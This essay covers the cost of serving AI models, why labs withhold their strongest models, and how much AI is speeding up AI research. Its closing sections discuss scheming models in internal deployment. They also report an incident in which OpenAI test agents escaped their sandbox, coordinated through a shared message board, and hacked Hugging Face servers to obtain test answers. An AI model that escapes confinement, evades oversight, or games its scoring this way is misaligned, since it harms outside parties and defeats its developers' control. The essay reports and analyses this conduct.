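Even if investors, lenders and staff all want a release, a lab may lose money on every answer it sells. More often the model would make some money, but less than the lab could earn by using the same chips for something else. Both problems depend on the cost of producing a token.

### From chips to tokens

A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which the model fits on one chip and the texts are short:

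time per step = the larger of (N × p ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

The model has N parameters, each stored in p bytes. The chip can read B bytes and do C calculations per second, and it handles b requests together. The left-hand expression is the reading time and the right-hand one is the arithmetic time. The chip reads and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time.

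To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. An Nvidia H100, rented for $2 an hour, takes about 21 thousandths of a second to do this for a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each. The arithmetic for one request takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Labs therefore group requests into batches, because one reading of the parameters serves the whole batch. The chip can generate a token for each of about 300 requests in the time it takes to generate one for a single request. A request running alone would cost about $11.80 per million tokens, and one in a batch of 300 would cost about 4 cents.

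Nobody gets down to 4 cents in practice, because chips fall short of their rated speeds and need memory for other things. Using a fuller model, Erdil estimates the cost at $0.27 for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model of this size, $1.31 for the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and $4.53 for GPT-4, though the GPT-4 figure assumes each parameter takes up twice as much memory. Bigger models cost more because the chips have more to read and calculate, and because the models have to run on many chips at once, which lose time passing results to each other.

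Long texts add a cost that batching can't spread, because each request has its own KV cache. This is a stored record of the text so far, which the system reads again for every new token. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 36 gigabytes. Erdil calculates that just reading it costs $6.06 per million output tokens. Input tokens are cheaper because the chips can process a whole prompt in parallel.

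### The cost per million tokens

A lab doesn't need to know any of this detail to work out what it is paying:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

Suppose a large model needs 64 chips that rent for $3 an hour each, or $192 an hour in total. If the chips produce 2 million tokens an hour, each million costs $96. Engineers might raise output to 8 million tokens an hour by using bigger batches or storing the parameters less precisely, which would lower the cost to $24 per million for the same model and rent. Erdil estimates that cutting each parameter of Llama 3 70B from 16 bits to 4 lowers the cost from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens.

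The cost per token also depends heavily on the number of customers. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran the open model Mixtral 8x7B on two H100s that cost $13.96 an hour. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 requests per second.

A very large model ties up dozens of chips even if only one person is using it, so a lab that restricts access to a few dozen partners may pay much more per token than one that serves the public. It can avoid some of this waste by running its own research jobs when partners leave capacity idle.

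### How long the model reasons

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and each reasoning token costs as much to produce as an answer token. At $24 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs about 1.2 cents. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer costs about 49 cents.

*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning on seven tests. Reasoning helped most where each step depends on the one before, as in competition mathematics and programming. It helped much less with questions that mainly require knowledge, since thinking longer can't recover a fact the model never learned. The gains also shrank quickly as reasoning increased. Moving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort raised its score on a set of graduate-level science questions by 0.3 percentage points and took roughly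 70% more tokens, by the paper's figures. A lab with an expensive model can therefore cap how long the model reasons and still sell it.

A high price per token doesn't by itself make a model too expensive to sell, because a larger model sometimes needs fewer tokens. Claude Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6, but Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos #3* that it used 4.9 times fewer tokens on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. Each task would have cost about the same, and Mythos Preview scored slightly higher. This is only one test, though, and if it is unusually favourable, it may not represent what customers do.

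### What list prices reveal

Labs rarely publish their serving costs, so outsiders look at prices instead.

| Model | Date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2025 | $2.50 | $10 |
| o1 | Early 2025 | $15 | $60 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | $15 | $75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 | $25 |
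| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

Prices can fall fast. Opus 4.5 cost a third as much as its predecessor, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. In April, Anthropic charged its Glasswing partners $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. By June it was charging $50 for Mythos 5, which it described as comparable to the earlier model or somewhat stronger. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now lists a starting price of $40.

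If hardware for such a model cost $96 per million output tokens, Anthropic would have made $29 on each million at the April price and lost $46 at the June one. Since a lab is unlikely to launch its main product at a loss, Anthropic had probably either cut its costs sharply in those nine weeks or charged far more than cost in April. We can't tell which from the prices alone. A lab short of chips has good reason to charge more than it needs to, because a high price keeps demand down.

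### What else the chips could do

Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that the cost of running AI chips matters less than their opportunity cost, which is the value a company gives up by not putting them to their best alternative use. The chips cost far more than the electricity they use, so a company that has them will run them constantly, and its main decision is what to run on them.

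Microsoft faced this choice when its cloud business, Azure, grew less than investors expected. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told them that the company had given chips to its own Copilot products and its researchers first. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the newest chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's own products had higher gross margins and that their customers were worth more in total.

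A model can make a profit on every token and still not be worth selling. Suppose the lab in the earlier example also has a smaller model, which produces 20 million tokens an hour on the same 64 chips, and that customers pay only for output.

| Use of the chips for one hour | Tokens produced | Price per million | Revenue | Profit after $192 for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 2 million | $125 | $250 | $58 |
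| Large model, better engineered | 8 million | $125 | $1,000 | $808 |
| Large model, better engineered, at a lower price | 8 million | $50 | $400 | $208 |
| Smaller model | 20 million | $25 | $500 | $308 |

If the lab charges $125 per million tokens and serves 2 million tokens an hour, the large model makes a profit of $58 an hour, but the smaller model would make $250 an hour more. The lab would have to charge $250 per million tokens for the large model to be equally profitable. At 8 million tokens an hour, the large model is much more profitable than the smaller one at $125 per million tokens, but less profitable at $50.

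Research also competes for the chips. It brings in no revenue, but the lab can compare what the chips would earn from serving a model with the rent for extra chips. If renting 64 more chips at short notice would cost $300 an hour, a lab that needs 64 for research shouldn't use its own to serve a model that earns $250 an hour. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term compute throughout the third quarter of 2026, so this comparison applied to it.

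This assumes that the lab has more work than its chips can handle. If the smaller model's customers and the lab's researchers already have all the computing they want, serving the large model adds almost nothing to the lab's costs, because it owes the $192 anyway under a take-or-pay contract. The lab should then sell the large model at any price above the cost of electricity. A model that is too expensive to serve during a shortage can be well worth selling a few months later, when new data centres open.

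### GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Opus

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it might not keep selling the model to developers. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes the company describing the model as "very large and compute-intensive". OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists the price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Based on the figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI's expensive GPT-4.5 might vanish from the API, leaving developers in limbo*, that was 30 times GPT-4o's input price and 15 times its output price.

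GPT-4.5 gave customers only a modest improvement for the money. In OpenAI's own tests, people preferred it to GPT-4o in about 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question. On an independent programming test that Willison cites, GPT-4.5 scored 45%, while the much cheaper o3-mini scored 60.4%.

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API on 14 July and recommended GPT-4.1 instead. A spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5, its largest-ever AI model* that GPT-4.1 performed as well or better in key areas at a much lower cost, and that OpenAI wanted to "prioritize building future models". In other words, OpenAI preferred to use the chips for other work. Paying ChatGPT users kept access to GPT-4.5 for the time being.

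One developer, replying to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), asked why the company didn't just double the price. A higher price would have driven away some of the remaining customers, so the chips would have run smaller batches and each token would have cost more to produce.

Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. It had planned to launch the model, the largest of its 3.5 series, in 2024, but removed it from its website that autumn. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a passage quoted by Willison, that the removal was a marketing decision to show only models that were available and had test results. Dario Amodei said Anthropic still planned to release the model but would not give a date. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports that he also said the small Claude 3.5 Haiku already matched the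 previous Opus model and was faster and cheaper to run. The next Opus model Anthropic released was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

Anthropic has not explained why it dropped Claude 3.5 Opus. In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training the model and that it performed well, but that the company had used it to improve the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, denied the following month that any larger model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. His denial leaves little support for the claim, often repeated as fact, that Anthropic kept a strong model private and used it to train a cheaper one.

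### Large models as teachers

Labs use large models to train cheaper ones. Anthropic said, in a statement quoted by Stratechery, that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller versions for customers.

The lab pays only once for the large model's answers used to train the smaller model. At $96 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of this training material would cost $960,000. If the lab then sold a trillion tokens, producing them would cost $96 million with the large model, or $9.6 million with the smaller model in the example, which costs $9.60 per million tokens. The lab could save tens of millions of dollars even after paying to train the smaller model.

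The smaller model usually loses some ability, most noticeably on hard tasks, but many customers prefer the lower price. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, a little over three weeks after Fable 5 came back on sale. It matched Fable 5 on many tasks at half the cost, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. Customers were already choosing cheaper models before then. Willison (2026) cites billing data from Ramp in which businesses spent 3.5 times as much on Opus 4.8 in July as on Fable 5, and he thinks Fable's price is the reason.

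A lab that can distil most of a model's ability into a cheaper one gives up much less by keeping the original private. It mainly loses the customers with the hardest problems, who would have paid the most per token.

### Did Anthropic hold Mythos back for lack of chips?

Some commentators doubted from the start that danger was the main reason Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. *The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, argued that Anthropic could not afford to run the model and that the real constraint was hardware. Stratechery made a milder argument, accepting that such a model could be a security threat but noting that Anthropic was already short of chips for the models it was selling. Subscribers pay a flat fee however much they use, so giving them Mythos would have made the shortage much worse. Restricting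 access also made the model harder for rivals to copy.

There is strong evidence that Anthropic was short of chips. A leaked draft of its announcement, quoted by the AI vendor WaveSpeed, described the model as "very expensive for us to serve". Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year. Revenue had then more than tripled in one quarter, an annual pace of eightyfold growth. Bloomberg reported in an article carried by The Edge Singapore that Anthropic had struggled at times to keep its services running.

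OpenAI used the shortage to win over its investors. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by Kim, describes a memo in which OpenAI put its 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts (the power its data centres can draw) and Anthropic's at 1.4. OpenAI was estimating a competitor's capacity while trying to impress investors, so its figure for Anthropic deserves some caution. The memo also cited Stratechery's argument about Mythos. When reporters asked for a response, Anthropic pointed to a new agreement with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts, according to Quartz (2026), but that capacity would only start to arrive in 2027.

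The White House objected when Anthropic proposed raising the number of organisations with access to Mythos from about 50 to about 120. It feared misuse, but it also doubted that Anthropic could serve so many without slowing the model down for government users, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, among the officials who thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors.

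However, the same episode counts against a shortage as the explanation for the hold, because Anthropic was trying to more than double the number of users and the government was resisting. A lab that is short of chips can also charge a high price, limit how much each customer uses, or leave the model out of flat-fee subscriptions instead of refusing customers.

Anthropic did this in June, when chips were still scarce. It gave customers who paid by use full access to Fable 5 from the first day. Subscribers were to have it for two weeks and then would have to buy credits to use it until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it in subscriptions again. The company said capacity was the reason. In April, by contrast, it had chosen customers by the work they did and refused everyone else at any price.

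The remaining restrictions are the best evidence that safety mattered. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost about the same to serve because they share an underlying model, so a lack of chips can't explain why only Mythos 5 is limited to vetted users.

The chip shortage may still explain some of the timing. Amodei told Chang that a company with enough demand can find more compute in "a month or two", which is about as long as Anthropic held the model back. Anthropic may have needed those weeks to find chips as well as to build safeguards, and it has published nothing that separates the two reasons. Most likely, Anthropic would have restricted the model's cybersecurity abilities even with plenty of chips, but the shortage made it easier to keep the whole model from the public.

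The shortage also made withholding Mythos cheaper. According to the interview's summary, Amodei said withholding it had hurt Anthropic commercially. But Anthropic's chips were already serving other models to paying customers, so it lost only the extra money Mythos would have earned on them. In the example above, a lab that withholds the better-engineered large model at $125 gives up $1,000 an hour if its chips would otherwise be idle, but only $500 if it can use them to serve the smaller model. If the large model still produces just 2 million tokens an hour, the lab makes more money by withholding it and serving the smaller model instead.

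## What does a lab gain by keeping its best model to itself?

A lab that finds a model too expensive to sell can still use it to help build the next one. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that labs will come to value this use more than sales. He expects the gap between internal and released models to widen because releasing a model will cost a lab more and bring it less.

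### Why the gap might widen

Part of the argument is that the same delay leaves the public further behind when models improve faster. If the pace of improvement doubles, a nine-week delay leaves the public as far behind as an 18-week delay did before.

Patel also expects the delays to get longer. Before a release, a lab has to build classifiers and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model in skills that its own researchers don't need, such as making animated videos or PowerPoint slides. All of this takes people away from research.

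Anthropic's experience supports Patel here, since it moved staff from other teams to work on Fable 5's safeguards. But AI that speeds up research can also write interfaces and classifiers, so some of this work should take less effort. A careful lab would also need many of the safeguards for its own use. Patel says the problems a lab must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before trusting a model to build its successor. If he is right, staying private saves a lab much less work than the list of tasks suggests, unless it is willing to skip that safety work. Release dates up to mid-2026 do not show the wait getting longer, though there are too few to rule it out.

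Labs may also keep their best models private for political reasons. Patel thinks AI is a year or two away from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish. If each new model then threatened another group of workers, a lab might fear that a release would provoke the public or the government, while private research would not.

The US government's order against Fable 5 in June fits this fear, but it also covered the restricted Mythos 5 and use by Anthropic's own foreign staff. Secrecy can also attract political attention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows about its private research. Keeping a model private may delay political trouble, but a lab can't count on avoiding it.

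The most important premise is Patel's view that a lab will earn far more in the long run by being first to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability) than by selling a bit more of its current models. Whether that justifies withholding its best model depends on how much being first is worth and how much withholding the model improves the lab's chances.

Suppose being first would be worth an extra $1 trillion to a lab in two years, or about $756 billion today at a 15% discount rate. In the earlier estimate, a six-month hold cost $22.5 billion in revenue if customers came back at once. The hold would pay for itself if it raised the lab's chance of being first by about 3 percentage points. If rivals caught up within months and being first was worth only $100 billion, the hold would have to raise that chance by about 30 percentage points.

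A lab can use a model for its own research and sell it at the same time, as Anthropic does with Claude. Withholding the model adds only the staff time and chips that selling it would have used, and the advantage of denying it to rivals. That advantage could be large, because a competitor's researchers could use a released model to speed up their own work. But a lab could keep some of that advantage by training the public version to refuse frontier AI research, which Patel thinks might be sensible.

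### How much AI speeds up research

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It published the estimate with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

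Anthropic reported in its prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. But a lab can write much more code without building better models any faster.

The best outside evidence on that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens.

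Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can clearly define success. The team would not have been surprised if the true speedup was 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public measurement behind this is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later improvement look faster than it was.

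METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, rather than 2 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

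Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic therefore seems to think it gains from keeping its research methods secret, as well as its models.

Outsiders who see only released models may also miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that they could conclude there was one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. That conclusion is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

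### Faster coding and faster progress

The available measures of Anthropic's speed differ enormously because they cover different stages of research.

| What is measured | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer | More than 45 times the 2024 level |
| How much faster staff feel they work | About 12 times |
| How fast models improve on well-specified tasks | About 2 times |

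The middle figure is the average answer in informal polls, in which staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. METR treated it as very loose evidence. Still, people could plausibly feel 12 times faster in a company whose models improve only twice as fast. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. AI has removed much of that delay, but the experiment still needs chips and may fail.

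Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how the two figures could fit together. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because labs use more training compute and because researchers find algorithms that get more out of the same compute. AI help with research speeds up only algorithmic progress, which therefore has to more than double in speed for the overall pace to double. It would have to be three times as fast if algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms had contributed two-thirds. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

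Researchers need both labour and experiments to find those algorithms. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that AI adds only labour. In her model, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so discovering algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, which raises her estimate to about 10 times as much labour.

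Cotra's result is close to what Anthropic's staff reported, but she calls it very uncertain. She also started from METR's conclusion that progress had doubled, so her calculation isn't independent evidence for it. It does show why a shortage of chips limits the gain from private use. In her model, a lab that gave its researchers 100 times as much AI labour but no more chips would find better algorithms only 10 times as fast.

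### AI building AI as a business plan

Anthropic plans to have its models build their successors, which Mowshowitz calls "closing the loop". That plan is a good reason to give its own researchers priority in using its best model, but it does not require Anthropic to withhold the model from customers.

In its early November filing, Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models. Anthropic meets this threshold when its models are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

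In August, Anthropic published a report saying that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2 and a statement that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

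Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes much bolder claims in a leaked letter that he sent to investors in his hedge fund, Situational Awareness, on 24 November. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) gives a detailed account of the letter in Chinese. Aschenbrenner expects 2027 to bring roughly three years' worth of progress at the old pace, and superintelligence to follow in 2028. He concedes that researchers who write 50 times as much code may run only about twice as many experiments, because chips are scarce. He thinks this will slow the acceleration but not stop it.

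Patel relies on the letter to argue that customers are becoming less important. In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), he cites the letter's estimate that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude usage, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. He also cites its estimate that more than 70% of the company's compute goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. He concludes that the labs are "RSI [recursive self-improvement] companies that happen to be serving users on the way".

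These estimates fit another in the letter, that Anthropic spent about 15% of its compute in September on running Claude for itself. If less than 30% served customers, staff would have used more than half as much of Claude as all customers combined. At the average prices customers paid in the third quarter, that usage would have sold for nearly $3 billion a month. Anthropic might not have found buyers for all of it, but the figure suggests that the company highly values its own use of Claude.

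The letter gives much less support to the idea that labs will stop needing customers. Aschenbrenner predicts that the frontier labs will together be earning more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. He suggests that 50,000 people could each spend $20 million a year on Claude. His forecast depends on labs continuing to sell very capable models, because nobody would pay that much for a weak one.

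Aschenbrenner also has a large financial stake in Anthropic, his fund's largest private investment. The fund invested when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, and the investment had gained about 14.8 times its value at the price of the share sale. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reported that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter. He therefore also needed to persuade his investors that his view of AI was still sound. His forecasts deserve more suspicion than his accounting. For example, he puts Anthropic's margin at 42% after all compute costs, which matches its reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and compute bill of $9.86 billion.

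### Can private use pay the bills?

If the letter's estimate is right, customers used less than 30% of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter. Their payments covered the cost of all the company's compute and left about $7 billion for staff and other costs. So customers take chips away from research, but they pay for far more chips than they use.

If Anthropic stopped serving customers and gave the freed chips to its researchers, they would have at most 43% more compute. In Cotra's simple model, that would speed up the search for better algorithms by about 20%. Anthropic could also train somewhat larger models, but it would give up $68 billion a year in revenue. A lab that withholds only its best model and keeps selling the others loses much less revenue, but it also frees fewer chips.

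A lab can use a private model to make its released models cheaper to run. The letter puts Anthropic's gross margin on serving customers at 86%, which implies that serving them cost about $2.4 billion in the third quarter. If a private model helped engineers halve that cost, Anthropic would save $1.2 billion a quarter, about twice its operating loss, provided it still had those customers to serve.

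### Selling results instead of access

A lab could also run the private model itself and sell what it produces. The buyer would get a repaired program or a promising molecule without ever sending the model a request. This would make misuse and distillation much harder, and the lab could charge for the value of the result. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a 36-hour research run that uses 31 million tokens, worth about $1,250 at the highest list prices. A buyer might pay many times that for a useful answer, although the lab would also have to pay for the failed runs.

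Software is probably the easiest place to start. A lab could examine a bank's code for flaws and return a list of repairs without giving the bank access to the model. But Anthropic's Glasswing partners found that confirming and fixing flaws took longer than finding them, so the lab would need many more engineers or would have to leave that work to the client. If the lab sold finished programs instead, it would compete with software companies that buy its models, and they could switch to another lab.

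Scientific results can be very valuable to the world and still earn a lab very little. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about what Anthropic received from customers every eight minutes in the third quarter. Discoveries that lead to products are worth more, but a lab has to patent them or keep them secret to profit from them.

Drug companies already pay for results of this kind. In January 2024, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, agreed to design molecules for Eli Lilly and Novartis, which together promised $82.5 million up front and nearly $3 billion more if the work reached certain goals. The up-front money equals less than half a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The rest could take many years to arrive because drugs have to go through clinical trials, and most drugs fail in them. Better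 AI may find better molecules, but it can't make patients respond to a treatment sooner.

Trading would bring in money faster. A lab could use its model to predict prices and trade with its own cash, which would require no customers, or it could sell the predictions to a fund. However, buying a lot of something pushes its price up, so a strategy earns less on each dollar as it grows. Jane Street, one of the most successful trading firms, made $20.5 billion in net trading revenue in 2024. Anthropic's compute contracts will cost about $117 billion a year from late 2027, nearly six times as much.

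A lab with a smaller compute bill might be able to fund itself entirely by selling discoveries made with its best model. Anthropic is more likely to use that income to supplement sales of its older models, at least until it has proved that it can sell discoveries on a much larger scale.

### What customers provide besides revenue

Customers also show a lab where its models fail. They bring messy files, vague instructions and unusual problems that the lab's researchers may never think to test. A model used mainly for AI research could become very good at that but stay poor at the office work that brings in most of the money, and customers might be disappointed when the lab released it.

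Feedback from customers may matter less for building the next model, because a lab can measure whether training code runs or an experiment succeeds, and its own staff are demanding users. Patel believes public use would also reveal problems with a model's behavior, which is one reason he wants to require labs to release a model before using it to build a successor. AdamYedidia, who agrees with most of the argument, doubts that a trouble-free release would show that a model was safe for that work.

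The companies that borrow to build data centres for Anthropic have to convince their lenders that Anthropic will still be paying in the 2030s, and rising sales are evidence that anyone can check. A lab could instead show lenders its private research under a confidentiality agreement, but they might not know how to judge it. METR's specialists spent eleven weeks on such evidence and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

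Some investors will put money into a lab with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever and two others founded in 2024, said it would not release a product until it had built superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, which is less than one month of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026.

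## Is a model safer when only its maker uses it?

A lab that sells nothing, as Safe Superintelligence intends, has no customers who could misuse its model. But its staff still use the model, others may want to steal it, and it may do harmful things that nobody asked for. Withholding a model greatly reduces the risk of misuse, but it reduces the other risks much less and can make some of them worse.

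### Misuse and theft

Suppose one person in a million would use a strong model to cause serious harm. Anthropic's 40 million smaller customers would include about 40 such people, while a staff of 5,000 would have a 0.5% chance of including at least one. The lab also interviews its staff and can see what they ask the model to do. The real difference is probably smaller, because a spy would deliberately apply for a job at a lab, but it is still very large.

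Withholding a model protects it less against theft than against distillation. Rivals can't train their own models on its outputs if they can't buy access, but its weights (the trained parameters) are still on the lab's computers. Anyone who copied the weights would get the model without the classifiers that protect a public version, because those are separate systems. Thieves also have more reason to steal a model if they can't buy access to it.

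The main defence is to limit who can access the weights. Wiblin (2026) reported in May that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and he knew of no such rule at Meta or xAI.

### Risks inside the lab

*AI Behind Closed Doors* set out the dangers of internal deployment at length in April 2025. One of its two main scenarios starts with a scheming model, which covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. The lab doesn't notice and uses the model for AI research, or even safety research. The model can then influence how the lab trains and tests the next model, and it gains access to more computers and data as the lab relies on it more.

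A model used inside a lab usually has fewer restrictions than the version customers use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that staff often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs.

Anthropic already uses an unreleased model in this way. In August 2026 it disclosed that its staff heavily used Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), they used it to write software and generate training data for other models. There is no evidence that Model 2 tampered with the data, but a scheming model doing the same work would have had the opportunity.

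In Apollo's other scenario, a lab uses its private models to speed up its research and gets further ahead of its competitors, which helps it build still better models. Outsiders might not notice, because the lab would not be selling anything new. Apollo feared that a company could quietly gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions.

Nothing like that has happened. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is far short of the scenario's "intelligence explosion". Still, Anthropic was able to decide in April 2026 which organisations would use Mythos Preview first. A general release would have made the model's abilities available to more people, but also to criminals.

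A lab would normally use a new model for research whether or not it also sold the model, so withholding it doesn't create most of these risks. Withholding makes them worse mainly by reducing outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper point out that users, researchers, journalists and competitors examine a public model and often expose its faults. Unless something goes wrong, outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them about a private model.

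### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explained in an update to its first statement that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had removed some of the safeguards in the versions customers use, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent, a copy of a model that works through many steps on its own, was supposed to work offline and separately from the others. But agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's research systems to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Then they searched other companies' computers for the answers to the test.

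An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack (cited in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

The agents behaved worst when they were stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then continued. Others refused to take part. Most agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would score them.

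The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, including test material that they copied to a public page. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and used four accounts on other services. The damage was limited, considering how much the agents could reach. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, and OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

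| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after the agents' activity crashes a system |
| 8 July | Agents get back online after OpenAI rebuilds the system |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
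| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI told the public two days after the alert, but about eight weeks after one of its teams saw the early signs. The people who handled the problem in early July didn't understand how significant those signs were. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and disclosed it before anyone had traced it to OpenAI.

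OpenAI's customers had better protection when using its models than its own testers did. When the company later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but had not switched them on for this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

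The incident shows that a model can harm outsiders even if its developer never gives them access to it. It doesn't prove that selling the prototype would have been safer. A lab also has to test a model's hacking ability before releasing it, so OpenAI would probably have run the same test.

### Anthropic's incidents

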